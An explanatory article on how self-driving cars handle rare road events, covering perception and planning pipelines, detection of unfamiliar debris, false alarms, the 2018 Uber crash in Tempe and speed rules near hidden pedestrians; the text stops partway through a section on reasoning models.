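# Edge cases in self-driving cars and whether rare events should set safety priorities

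## How a self-driving car perceives the road, and what counts as an edge case

A self-driving car uses an automated driving system. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, defines this system in its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) as the hardware and software that together can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. Several companies now run such cars as taxis with nobody at the wheel. The largest American operator is Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving project.

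Nearly everything a self-driving car meets is routine, but occasionally something unusual happens, such as a ball rolling out between two parked cars into a residential street with no child in sight. People disagree about how far such events should set safety priorities. One view is that a car is only as safe as its handling of them. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, takes this view in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, where he writes that safety is "won or lost on the so-called edge cases". The other view is that most harm on the road comes from ordinary human errors such as speeding, drunk driving and distraction, and that designing for rare events misses the bigger gain in safety.

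How software handles edge cases matters less in cars that only assist a driver, because the driver is there to deal with them. ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) sorts automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At Levels 1 and 2, the software steers, brakes or accelerates, but a person must watch the road throughout and step in when something odd appears. At Level 3, the person may look away but must take over on request. At Level 4, nobody in the car has to do anything as long as the car stays within set limits, and Level 5 has no such limits. When a car has no driver, the software must handle unexpected events such as a rolling ball, and a UN regulation that UN News (2026) reported in June requires it to perform at least as well as a competent human driver.

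Waymo argues that gradual improvements to driver assistance do not lead to driverless operation, and has called that route a "false summit". Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, reads the remark as aimed at Tesla. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, but if a human driver takes over in rare events, years can pass without anyone finding out how the software would have handled them alone.

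### From sensor readings to a chosen path

Suppose a Waymo car is driving at 25 miles an hour, about 11 metres a second, down the street where the ball is. According to Waymo (2024), its sixth-generation vehicle has 13 cameras, 4 lidar units and 6 radar units, with overlapping views out to 500 metres. Cameras record enough colour and detail to read a sign or tell a red light from a green one, but they depend on light from the scene. Lidar supplies its own light by sending out laser beams, and the reflections build up a three-dimensional picture of the surroundings, which Waymo (2026) describes as a point cloud. Radar tracks velocity and works through the heavy rain, fog or dust that obscures a camera. The car also stores a detailed map. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the map as one more input, which frees computing power for whatever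 is new on the street.

Perception software turns sensor readings into a list of objects. It matches lidar distances to the camera pixels that cover the same spot (engineers call this sensor fusion) to place each object in three-dimensional space. The list might include two parked cars at the kerb, a small round object rolling left to right at walking pace, the road surface and a lamp post. Each entry has a position, a size, a speed and usually a label.

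The prediction system uses that list and the last few seconds of movement to estimate what each object is likely to do next. Here, it predicts that the parked cars will probably stay still and that the ball will cross the lane and stop against the far kerb. But the list doesn't include a child, so a predictor that only extrapolates the movement of listed objects can't anticipate one.

Planning software uses the detected objects, their predicted movements, the map and the route to compare possible paths, such as holding speed, slowing down, braking hard or steering around an obstacle. It chooses one based on collision risk, legality, comfort and progress, and outputs a trajectory, which is a series of positions and speeds for the next few seconds. Control software converts that trajectory into steering and braking. In Waymo's cars, a separate validation layer also checks every proposed trajectory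 against physical limits and traffic law. The sequence repeats many times a second with new sensor readings.

Dividing the work like this gives each module a clear technical goal and lets engineers see fairly well which one failed, as *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains. But engineers may tune perception to score well on detection tests that have little to do with good driving, and the planner works from a summary that omits part of what the sensors recorded. If the list reads "small object, slow, harmless", the software that sets the speed may never receive the information that the object is a toy, or that a pair of feet is visible beneath the parked car.

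### How newer systems merge the stages

"End-to-end" driving is meant to address that loss. The term originally meant a single neural network that took in camera images and put out steering commands, with no list of objects in between. Guan and colleagues point out that most current systems called end-to-end still represent objects, maps and forecasts internally, but engineers train all the stages together towards the final driving behaviour. When the planned path is wrong, training sends the error back through every stage and adjusts what the earlier stages record, so perception learns to keep the information that matters for driving.

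*Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes three connected parts of Waymo's current system. A sensor fusion encoder quickly combines camera, lidar and radar data into objects and learned numerical descriptions of the scene. A vision-language model, a network that handles both images and text, works more slowly to interpret what the scene means. Waymo trained it using Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model. A "world decoder" uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and generate the car's trajectory. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning on the road ahead. The lanes beside it may be geometrically clear, so the encoder detects nothing in the way, but the vision-language model signals the car to turn around or take another route. The encoder matters more when something appears from behind a parked car, because a language model's response time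 is long and hard to predict.

Tesla, Wayve and Waabi use end-to-end networks, which process raw sensor data and directly output steering commands, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety bar at the scale at which it operates. The two approaches may be closer than either side suggests. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* notes that Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system". It also cites Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov as saying that end-to-end describes a way of training that engineers can apply to systems with or without modules.

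Merging the stages gives a faint clue about a rare event a better chance of reaching the planner. But engineers may find it harder to work out which new training data would correct an error the merged system has learned. Koopman offers this difficulty as a speculative explanation for why retraining has sometimes failed to fix a known fault.

### Four terms, and a dispute over one of them

The operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and hours in which a system's makers intend it to drive. Standardland's *ODD* gives two examples: a system that drives only on access-controlled freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather, and a vehicle that stays within a defined area, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour. Makers can exclude some hard situations by narrowing the domain. Koskinen and Barnard (2021) observed, at a European workshop on the subject, that a system that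 drives only on empty roads has no edge cases involving pedestrians. But narrowing the domain can't exclude the ball, because a robotaxi has to work on residential streets in fair weather.

An input is out-of-distribution when it is unlike the model's training data. Koopman gives the example of a system trained on dry days and wet days. A damp road after rain falls between the two groups, and the software may arbitrarily treat it as either. A frozen road is far outside both, so the training gives no basis for a response.

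The long tail is the many different situations that are each rare but together occur often. They are hard to sample. Koopman writes that someone who studied a million lottery tickets would probably find no jackpot, although jackpots exist and are the point of the lottery. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a search of 6,391,012 miles of Waymo driving logs. Automated rules and an AI model picked out 6,888 miles as long-tail, about 0.1 per cent, and human reviewers kept roughly 30 per cent of those, or 0.03 per cent of the total. The real share could be higher, because the rules relied on labels from existing detection software, and events that the software didn't label would be hard to find.

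The definition of "edge case" is contested. BSI's *Edge case* (2022), a glossary entry from the British standards body, defines it as a "rare but plausible" value of a single parameter in a scenario, and calls a combination of such values a "corner case". ARCADE (2021), a European project on automated driving, found that official bodies use different definitions and that engineers are split between two approaches. Some try to deduce edge cases in advance by analysis. Others hold that edge cases are unforeseeable by definition and can be found only by monitoring cars on the road. The most useful definition is a situation that is rare, or new to the system, and that the system's design or training may not cover.

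Koopman defines edge cases more broadly, as anything under-represented in the training data, however common it is on the street. He adds that any mistake by a car without an equipment fault is by definition an edge case. This makes good engineering sense because it stops a company from excusing a failure as a freak event. But it also nearly settles the main question by definition, since if every error is an edge case, edge cases must determine how safe the car is. Tech Brew, a technology news site, uses the term more narrowly and excludes robotaxis' trouble with school buses because school buses are relatively common.

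### Rare, missing from the data, or dangerous

Much of the confusion about edge cases comes from treating three separate properties as one. A situation can be rare in the world, absent from the training data, or dangerous, and none of these implies the others.

Ed Olson, who runs the self-driving company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew the example of a person walking down the street with a disco ball. This is rare, and harmless if the person stays on the pavement. Training can still include it, because engineers can generate scenes that no car has recorded. Waymo (2026) reports billions of miles of such virtual driving.

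If a model is trained only on winter footage, its data will contain no trees in leaf, even though they are common and harmless. Night driving is a more realistic example. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) counts night scenes as long-tail data because 88 per cent of scenarios come from daytime, even though night is an everyday condition.

A speeding driver approaching a junction is dangerous but has neither of the other two properties, because speeding drivers turn up daily and every large set of driving data includes plenty of them. The argument for putting common human errors first concerns cases like this one, while the argument for putting rare events first concerns cases with all three properties, or at least the last two.

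### Why rarity depends on the size of the fleet

An event that is rare for one driver can be frequent for a large fleet, because the expected number of encounters is the rate per mile multiplied by the miles driven. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year for 50 years covers 600,000 miles, and so would expect to meet an event that happens on average once every 600,000 miles just once in a lifetime. According to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), Waymo adds about 50 million driverless miles a quarter, or nearly 4 million a week. Its fleet would meet the same event about six times a week, and an event that happens once in 100 million miles about twice a year.

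*Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) relays a report that the company wants to grow its fleet from roughly 4,000 cars to 20,000 in 14 months. If each car covered the same distance as now, the once-in-a-lifetime event would occur about 30 times a week across the larger fleet. The risk per trip would not increase, because the rate per mile would be the same, but engineers could no longer treat the event as hypothetical.

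As a fleet expands into new cities, it also encounters new events, such as local driving customs. Koopman lists several, including the "Pittsburgh left", in which a driver turns across oncoming traffic just as the light goes green. But a fleet that encounters something 300 times a year also collects 300 recordings of it, so the event can soon be added to the training data if a person or software notices it in the logs.

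### Three kinds of rare case

Rare cases cause difficulty at different stages of the system. An unknown object, such as a mattress on the motorway, is a problem for perception. It is in plain view, but the software may have no category for it and still has to determine whether something is there, whether it is solid, and whether the car can safely drive over it.

Perception can work perfectly and still miss a hazard that is not yet visible. The standard example is a child hidden behind a parked car, which *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses to illustrate what it calls reasoning. When a ball rolls into the road, the system has to infer that a child may follow and slow down before any child is visible.

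In a dilemma case, every available action is likely to harm someone. The software may have detected every object and forecast every movement correctly, but its planner must still choose among bad trajectories.

Some awkward situations fit none of these descriptions well. A police officer waving traffic away from a closed road is a familiar object in full view, and nobody need come to harm, but the gesture is hard to interpret. Koopman gives the example of a stop sign on a pole with a person's hand on it. The car should stop and then go if the pole is fixed in the ground, but if a road worker is holding it up, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. Olson finds cases that depend on human behaviour harder than odd-looking objects, which general-purpose vision software already handles fairly well.

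## Detecting objects the system was never trained to recognise

AAA Foundation's *The Safety Impact of Road Debris* (2025) estimates that in an average year from 2018 to 2023, debris played a part in about 53,000 police-reported crashes in the United States, which injured 5,467 people and killed 72. No national database records debris in enough detail to count these crashes, so the researchers read 901 crash reports from Michigan and applied the proportions they found to national figures. Vehicle parts, mostly tyres, accounted for 29 per cent of the debris crashes in the sample, and fallen cargo such as sofas, mattresses and kayaks for 19 per cent. In another 21 per cent, the police recorded the object as unknown.

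Engineers can train a car to recognise mattresses and tyres, but they can't collect examples of everything that might land in a lane.

### Why a fixed list of categories fails

Perception software usually includes a classifier, a network that gives each camera pixel or lidar point a label from a list engineers fix before training. A common list for lidar has 19 labels, such as road, car and building. For each point, the network computes a raw score for every label, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The list has no label for "none of these", so a mattress gets whichever known label scores highest. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) shows a classifier labelling an armchair in the lane as "road". Road is about the worst label for an obstacle, because the planner chooses where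 to drive from the areas labelled road.

Detectors that draw boxes around whole objects tend instead to miss unfamiliar objects. They output a box only when the score for some known category is high enough, and treat everything else as background. A mattress that looks little like a car or a person gets no box, so the planner receives no information about it.

Adding a category called "other" only partly helps, because the network has to learn it from examples too. The obvious source of examples is the points in driving data that nobody assigned to a category. Li and colleagues found that these are mostly a few repetitive things, such as rubbish bins, parking meters and lamps. A network trained on them learns to detect those objects but may still miss others, such as an armchair.

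### Scoring how unfamiliar something looks

The simplest remedy uses the classifier's own doubt. Mu, Chen and Xu (2026), in *LARAD*, start from a standard score for each pixel:

anomaly score = 1 − max(p₁, p₂, …, p_K)

Here p₁ to p_K are the probabilities of the K known labels. If the classifier gives part of the mattress 0.40 for wall, 0.35 for car and 0.25 for road, the score is 0.60. A patch of tarmac with 0.98 for road scores 0.02. The software flags every pixel whose score exceeds a chosen threshold.

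This method fails when the classifier is confidently wrong. If it gives the armchair a probability of 0.97 for road, the anomaly score is only 0.03, too low to flag the armchair. Softmax is part of the problem because it depends only on the differences between raw scores. Raw scores of 12, 9 and 9 produce the same probabilities as scores of 2, −1 and −1, although the first set indicates a strong match and the second a weak one. "Energy" scores avoid this by combining the raw scores directly, which preserves their overall size.

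Lidar training data is also uneven, with far more points from roads and buildings than from bicycles. The network's predictions are therefore less confident for bicycles, even though it has a label for them. A single fixed threshold on the anomaly score can then flag a bicycle as unknown and miss a chair that the network was never trained to recognise. Li and colleagues trained an extra module to learn the usual pattern of scores for each category and adjust the anomaly score when a new point departs from that pattern.

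In reconstruction methods, engineers train a network to redraw ordinary road scenes, then compare each camera image with the redrawn version. A network that was never trained on mattresses should redraw one badly, and the mismatch shows where the object is. But a flexible network may redraw the mattress too well for it to stand out, while a less capable one may also distort shadows and road markings, causing false alarms. Redrawing every frame also takes a lot of computing, and Mu and colleagues report that the best current methods have moved away from reconstruction for that reason.

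Feature-distance methods use the network's internal description of a pixel or point, which is a long list of numbers. Software stores typical descriptions for each known category and measures how far a new description is from the nearest stored one. A large distance suggests an unknown object. These methods can miss unknown objects because the network learned its descriptions to separate the known categories. If nothing in training required it to distinguish black rubber from black tarmac, a strip of tyre may have nearly the same description as the road under it.

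All these methods are better at finding things that look strange than things that are in the wrong place. Mu and colleagues give the example of a traffic cone, which has the same texture whether it is harmless at the roadside or dangerous in the lane. They trained a detector on images in which they had moved ordinary roadside objects onto the road. It did well on most tests but fell behind on very small, isolated obstacles, which they attribute to its reliance on the surrounding layout.

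### Asking only whether something is there

A car can also detect an object without identifying it, by checking whether the space ahead is occupied. With lidar, the software first fits a surface to the points from the ground. It then groups points above this surface that are close together and treats each group as an obstacle. A mattress 25 centimetres thick produces such a group whether or not any network was trained to recognise it.

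An occupancy grid extends this idea to all the space around the car by dividing it into small cells, perhaps 20 centimetres wide. When a laser pulse returns from 40 metres away, the cells along the beam were probably empty and the cell at the end probably contains something. The software updates each cell's probability of being occupied with every scan, so a stray reflection has little lasting effect, while repeated returns from a real object raise the probability. The planner keeps the car out of occupied cells, whatever they contain. Neural networks can also estimate a grid from camera images, but they depend on training examples again.

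Geometric detection works badly for small or distant objects because lidar beams spread out. A lidar with 128 beams spread evenly over 45 degrees from top to bottom would have gaps of about 0.35 degrees between neighbouring beams, or 60 centimetres at 100 metres. An object 20 centimetres tall could sit between two beams until the car is about 33 metres away. At 30 mph, that leaves two and a half seconds. At 70 mph, it leaves about one second, and the car needs about 70 metres to stop, even with hard braking. Denser or additional lidar units reduce the problem, but the gaps still widen with distance.

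Flat objects are hard to detect because a plank a few centimetres thick rises no higher than the errors in the fitted ground surface. Dark objects reflect little laser light, so a distant black object may return only a few points, or none. Both problems matter because shed tyres, which are black and often lie low on the road, make up a large share of real debris.

An occupied cell also does not record an object's weight or hardness. A cardboard box and a concrete block of the same size fill the same cells, but a car should brake much harder for the block. Some newer systems use a vision-language model to make that judgement. *UniUGP* (2025), from ByteDance's Seed research team, describes one trained on videos of rare obstacles and accidents that outputs a path and a written explanation of the scene. Mu and colleagues are doubtful about relying on such models for this task, because the models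 can name many objects but have no explicit method for checking whether an object belongs where it is. Even correct detection does not guarantee a safe response, since a robotaxi has detected a flooded road and driven on.

### How well current methods score

Researchers compare anomaly detectors on recorded scenes in which people have marked the unknown objects by hand, and they mostly report two numbers. Average precision (AP) is the percentage of flagged pixels that belong to unknown objects, averaged over thresholds from strict to loose. A perfect detector scores 100. FPR95 is the percentage of ordinary pixels that the detector also flags when its threshold is loose enough to catch 95 per cent of the unknown pixels, so a lower score is better.

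Camera methods have improved quickly on the older benchmarks. One of these is SegmentMeIfYouCan, which followed collections such as Lost and Found and Fishyscapes. In Mu and colleagues' comparison, the best average precision on it rose from 49.10 for a method published in 2022 to 96.59 for their own. But *ClimaOoD* (2025) criticises the early collections for covering mainly clear weather and the later ones for being small. RoadAnomaly, another widely used test, has only 60 images, according to *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025).

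Mu and colleagues report an AP of 94.13 and an FPR95 of 3.96 on RoadAnomaly. These are strong results, but a false-positive rate of 3.96 per cent means that later software would have to discard about 41,500 wrongly flagged pixels in every 1,024-by-1,024 frame. Small differences between the leading methods mean little, because published figures disagree. Mu and colleagues list an AP of 87.13 for the OoDDINO method on this test, while *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation* lists 95.21. The latter paper also reports an AP of 50.02 and an FPR95 of 61.55 for a large general-purpose vision model that was not trained on anomalies. This is some evidence against Olson's view that general-purpose vision software already copes fairly well with odd-looking objects, although marking an object's exact pixels is harder than noticing it.

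Lidar results are much weaker. In *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) released the first public set of road anomalies with detailed three-dimensional labels. It includes objects that the researchers met in traffic and others that they placed on the road, such as buckets, chairs and surfboards. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists an AP of 6.94 for a standard method that combines several networks. The method found fewer than a fifth of the objects, yet it scored 90.93 out of 100 on AUROC, a third common metric that measures how reliably a detector ranks unknown points above ordinary ones. Unknown points are so rare that a detector can rank them well and still produce more false detections than correct ones.

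Li and colleagues raised the AP on STU's test scenes to 61.31 in April 2026, more than ten times the previous best, but STU covers only clear daytime driving. In October, Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) published *DriveOSS*, a set of 12,661 frames that adds night, cloud, rain and snow. They also require each system's threshold to be fixed on one group of scenes before the system is run on the test scenes, which is closer to what a real car has to do. They conclude that unseen objects remain a major challenge. Their set can't yet show how much bad weather matters, because it has only two test sequences each for night, rain and snow, and about three-quarters of the marked unknown points in the test scenes come from clear conditions.

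### The price of false alarms

A lower threshold detects more debris but also produces more false alarms. Suppose a car travelling at 30 mph has a detector that processes 10 frames a second and wrongly reports an obstacle in 1 frame out of every 100,000, with each frame independent of the others. The car would average one false alarm every 2.8 hours, or 83 miles. If debris that needs a reaction appears once in 10,000 miles, there would be about 120 false alarms for each real event. At that rate, Waymo's fleet, which drives 50 million miles a quarter, would have 600,000 false alarms a quarter.

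Engineers can require the object to appear in three more frames before the car reacts. This delays the reaction by 0.3 seconds, in which the car travels 4 metres at 30 mph or 9 metres at 70 mph. False alarms fall by much less than they would if frames were independent, because a shadow that resembles an obstacle in one frame usually resembles it in the next. With independent frames, even one extra frame would nearly eliminate false alarms, because two in a row would occur only about once in 8 million miles.

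The harm from a false alarm depends on how the car reacts. Easing off the accelerator does little harm, but hard braking can lead to a collision from behind, and swerving may be worse. The AAA Foundation estimates that drivers who crashed after avoiding an object accounted for 11 per cent of debris crashes but 49 per cent of the deaths. These figures suggest that a car shouldn't swerve on weak evidence, though they don't prove that hitting the object would have been safer, since crash records leave out drivers who swerved successfully.

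Tesla owners have experienced this kind of false alarm, which they call phantom braking. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars with driver assistance. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the agency received 1,182 complaints from owners. A typical report described a car on a fast road losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, with no vehicle ahead in its lane. Those figures range from mild slowing to near-emergency braking. Many drivers mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. Some of Tesla's data also correlated with the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone.

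NHTSA closed the case in June 2026 without requiring any action. It had identified no collisions, and after Tesla changed its software in early 2022, reports fell to 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The agency said that closing the case did not rule out a defect. The complaint numbers are only a rough guide because they rose with news coverage. Drivers typically overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator, which nobody can do in an empty robotaxi.

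### The 2018 crash in Tempe

Uber's worry about false alarms contributed to the best-documented failure of this kind. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road with street lights and a 45 mph limit, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

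| Seconds before impact | Label | Forecast or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
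| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; one-second pause on braking begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Pause ends; alert sounds and car plans a gradual slowdown |

The sensors detected the pedestrian when the car was about 107 metres away and travelling at 44 mph, and the system tracked her until the crash. But each time the software changed its label for her, it discarded her movement history. It treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and could forecast such a crossing only if it had continuously labelled the person as a pedestrian. It never gave her that label. As a result, its forecasts alternated between a stationary object and a vehicle or bicycle moving along the next lane, while she walked steadily across the road.

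The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to hold back emergency braking for one second, so that it could recheck the hazard or the safety driver could take over. The company told investigators this was because false alarms might cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. The car did not alert the driver when the pause began, and it travelled about 19 metres during the pause. After that, the software was designed to brake hard only if braking could prevent the collision altogether. It was too late for that, so the car sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually. The safety driver took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 39 mph.

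She had been streaming a television show on her phone, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Uber had removed the second staff member from its test cars the previous autumn, and it rarely checked the video from inside them.

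Uber's system also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with that feature on, using 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

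### A failure of recognition or of design?

The software's design did more to cause the crash than its failure to recognise the object. The sensors had detected the object at 107 metres, and stopping from 44 mph takes about 28 metres at the strongest braking Uber's software allowed. If the software had kept the object's past positions each time it changed the object's label, it could have calculated that the object was moving towards the car's lane, even without identifying it.

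Removing the one-second pause would probably have cut the impact speed only from 39 mph to about 35, because Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up. Without that limit, a rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that full braking from the moment the software recognised the emergency would have cut the impact speed to under 20 mph. A correct forecast two seconds earlier would have made far more difference than removing the pause.

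Uber changed all these rules after the crash. The new software kept an object's history when its label changed, allowed for people crossing anywhere, and braked without a pause, even if braking could only make the impact less severe. In Uber's simulation, the new version braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman. The simulation can't show which change mattered most, because the new version also correctly labelled her as a pedestrian, at 88 metres. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the pause, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop.

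The NTSB named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers, the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. It treated the wrong labels as an expected limitation of a system under development, one that Uber should have covered with other safeguards.

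The event was not rare either. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and its safety drivers told investigators that they routinely saw people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber trained those drivers to watch for such people but had not designed its software to account for them.

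## Slowing for a child who may follow the ball

The pedestrian in Tempe was in view for more than five seconds. A child who runs out from between parked cars after a ball may be in view for less than one second, so the ball is useful mainly as an earlier warning.

### How much the ball changes the odds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how strong a warning the ball can be. The figures here are invented to show the method. Suppose that cars pass a parked vehicle 100 million times, and that on 100 of those passes a child is about to run out. Before any ball appears, the probability of a child is one in a million. Suppose also that a ball comes out ahead of the child on 10 of those 100 passes, and that on 50 other passes a ball rolls out with nobody after it. A ball then appears on 60 passes, and a child follows on 10 of them:

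P(child | ball) = P(ball | child) × P(child) / P(ball) = 0.1 × 0.000001 / 0.0000006 ≈ 0.17

The ball raises the probability from one in a million to about one in six. If stray balls were ten times as common, the probability would be about 2 per cent, still nearly 20,000 times the starting figure. A school gate at drop-off time also raises the probability, but by less.

A planner can use this probability to choose a speed by weighing the expected harm at each speed against the delay. Suppose that slowing from 25 to 17 mph for 40 metres, which adds 1.7 seconds, would prevent a collision whenever a child ran out. Preventing one collision would take six slowdowns when a ball has appeared, for a total delay of 10 seconds, compared with a million slowdowns and about 470 hours of delay when there is no ball.

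Engineers can program the software to add an imaginary pedestrian at the edge of the hidden area when it has not detected a child, and to plan as if that person might step out.

### Stopping distance and impact speed

The distance a car needs to stop is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

where v is its speed, t is the reaction time and a is the rate of braking. The first term is the distance the car covers before the brakes act, and the second is the distance it covers while braking. At 25 mph (11.2 metres a second), with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and hard braking at 7 m/s², the car travels 5.6 metres before braking and 8.9 metres while braking, or 14.5 metres in all.

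If the child appears at a shorter distance s, the car hits the child at

impact speed = √(v² − 2a(s − vt))

provided the brakes have come on by then. Otherwise it hits the child at full speed.

| Approach speed | Reaction time | Stopping distance | Impact speed if the child appears 10 m ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 1.5 s | 25.7 m | 25 mph |
| 25 mph | 0.5 s | 14.5 m | 18 mph |
| 17 mph | 1.5 s | 15.5 m | 17 mph |
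| 17 mph | 0.5 s | 7.9 m | No collision |

If a driver approaches at 25 mph and takes 1.5 seconds to react, reacting one second faster would cut the impact speed to 18 mph. Approaching 8 mph more slowly, with the same reaction time, would cut it to 17 mph. In this example, only doing both prevents the collision. Approach speed has such a large effect because it increases both the distance covered before braking and the braking distance, which grows with the square of speed.

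### Hand-written rules for hidden areas

Engineers can build this arithmetic directly into a planner. Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*, rearranged the stopping formula to give the highest speed at which a car could still stop for someone stepping out from behind a parked vehicle:

maximum speed = √(t²a² + 2as) − ta

Here s is the distance from the car to the point where the person would enter its path. As the car approaches the hidden area, s shrinks and the permitted speed falls. The limit applies only while someone could still get in front of the car before it passes.

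The researchers chose moderate assumptions: a pedestrian walking at 1.6 metres a second, a reaction time of one second and braking at 6.5 m/s². Even so, a car passing one metre from a parked motorhome on a 50 km/h road had to start slowing about 20 metres before it and travel a short distance at less than one metre a second. In a simulated narrow street with three motorhomes, the rule lengthened the trip from 16.8 to 29.1 seconds. With worst-case assumptions of black ice, slow reactions and sprinting pedestrians, the trip took 76 seconds.

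The moderate version still leaves some risk, because children can run much faster than 1.6 metres a second and can jump out of a parked car. Leaving more room at the side helps a great deal, and with a wide enough gap the limit hardly applies, but oncoming traffic often makes this impossible. Sensors at the car's front corners also help because they can see round a parked vehicle sooner than sensors on the roof or windscreen. Graubohm and colleagues conclude that developers should not decide alone which collisions a car may treat as unavoidable, since each assumption about pedestrians affects how much risk those pedestrians face.

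Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), a framework from the driving-technology company Mobileye, deals with this by defining how a car must behave toward other road users. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) sets out the original version. Two cars are in a dangerous situation when they are too close, both lengthways and sideways, to guarantee that they can avoid each other. Each car must then make a "proper response", such as braking at no less than a set rate after a set response time. The paper proves that no two cars on a multi-lane road will collide if every car always responds properly, because any collision must begin with a dangerous situation and the proper responses end that situation before the cars touch.

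The proof depends on both parties following the rules, which a child chasing a ball will not do. For a pedestrian who emerges from a hidden area, RSS therefore uses a test of whether the car is to blame. According to Graubohm and colleagues, the car is not to blame if it stops accelerating as soon as the pedestrian could be seen, and if its average speed from then until the collision is lower than the pedestrian's. They calculate that passing this test may require driving at less than 10 km/h (6 mph) near hidden areas, even before anyone appears. Yet Mobileye, in its own documents, describes slowing down for every person who might be hidden as "too defensive". A car can also pass the test and still hit the child, so the test is a better guide to liability than to harm.

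*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) describes a less drastic rule. Its planner predicts that visible vehicles will continue at constant speed, but keeps an emergency plan to brake as hard as possible after a delay of 0.2 seconds. The car slows in advance so that this plan would still work if a stationary vehicle were just beyond the visible road. In a simulation with a vehicle hidden behind the crest of a hill, a planner without this rule could not stop in time, while the new one slowed before the crest and stopped. A stationary vehicle is an easier test than a child, who can enter the car's path from the side at any distance.

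All these rules depend on where the hidden areas are and how fast something might come out. They treat a gap between parked cars the same way whether or not a ball has just rolled out of it, so engineers must choose between slowing at every gap and accepting the risk at all of them. Engineers could add a rule for balls, but they would then need others for scooters, dogs and open car doors, and that list would be incomplete for the same reason the list of object categories is.

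### Learning caution from examples

A network trained on recorded driving could learn to slow for a ball without a rule telling it to, if the drivers in the recordings slowed for one. But few recordings will show a driver doing this, and even fewer will show a child following the ball. The drivers may also set a poor example. Graubohm and colleagues observe that even prudent drivers do not usually slow to a crawl past places where a child could be hidden, so a network that imitates them will not either.

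Simulation can supply better examples. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes scenes in which a pedestrian steps out from a hidden area. The pedestrian is a child in one case out of five. A rule-based "expert" drives the car, and the model learns from its driving. The expert slows to a safe speed before anyone is visible, stops if necessary, and moves off half a second after the pedestrian has gone 1.5 metres past the centre of the car's path.

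Each scene also has a second version in which nobody appears. The expert approaches exactly as it does when a pedestrian emerges, passes the danger point at the reduced speed and then accelerates. This should teach the model to slow because of the hidden area, whether or not someone is there. The caution still comes from a hand-written rule, though, because engineers decided how the expert drives.

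### Models that reason in words

Vision-language models can also make a car more cautious, because they have learned from ordinary text that children run after balls. Such a model can generate text saying that a child may follow the ball and that the car will slow down, and then output a trajectory. Yu and colleagues think this approach is promising but that its slow reasoning is an unresolved problem. The reasoning may still be fast enough when the ball appears well before the child.

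But the stated reasoning is useless if the trajectory doesn't follow it. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* tests for this using KITScenes LongTail, a set of 1,000 nine-second driving scenarios that researchers recorded in south-west Germany over two years. The scenarios include road closures, accidents, construction zones, bad weather, night driving and overtaking at more than 100 km/h. The test used 400 of them.

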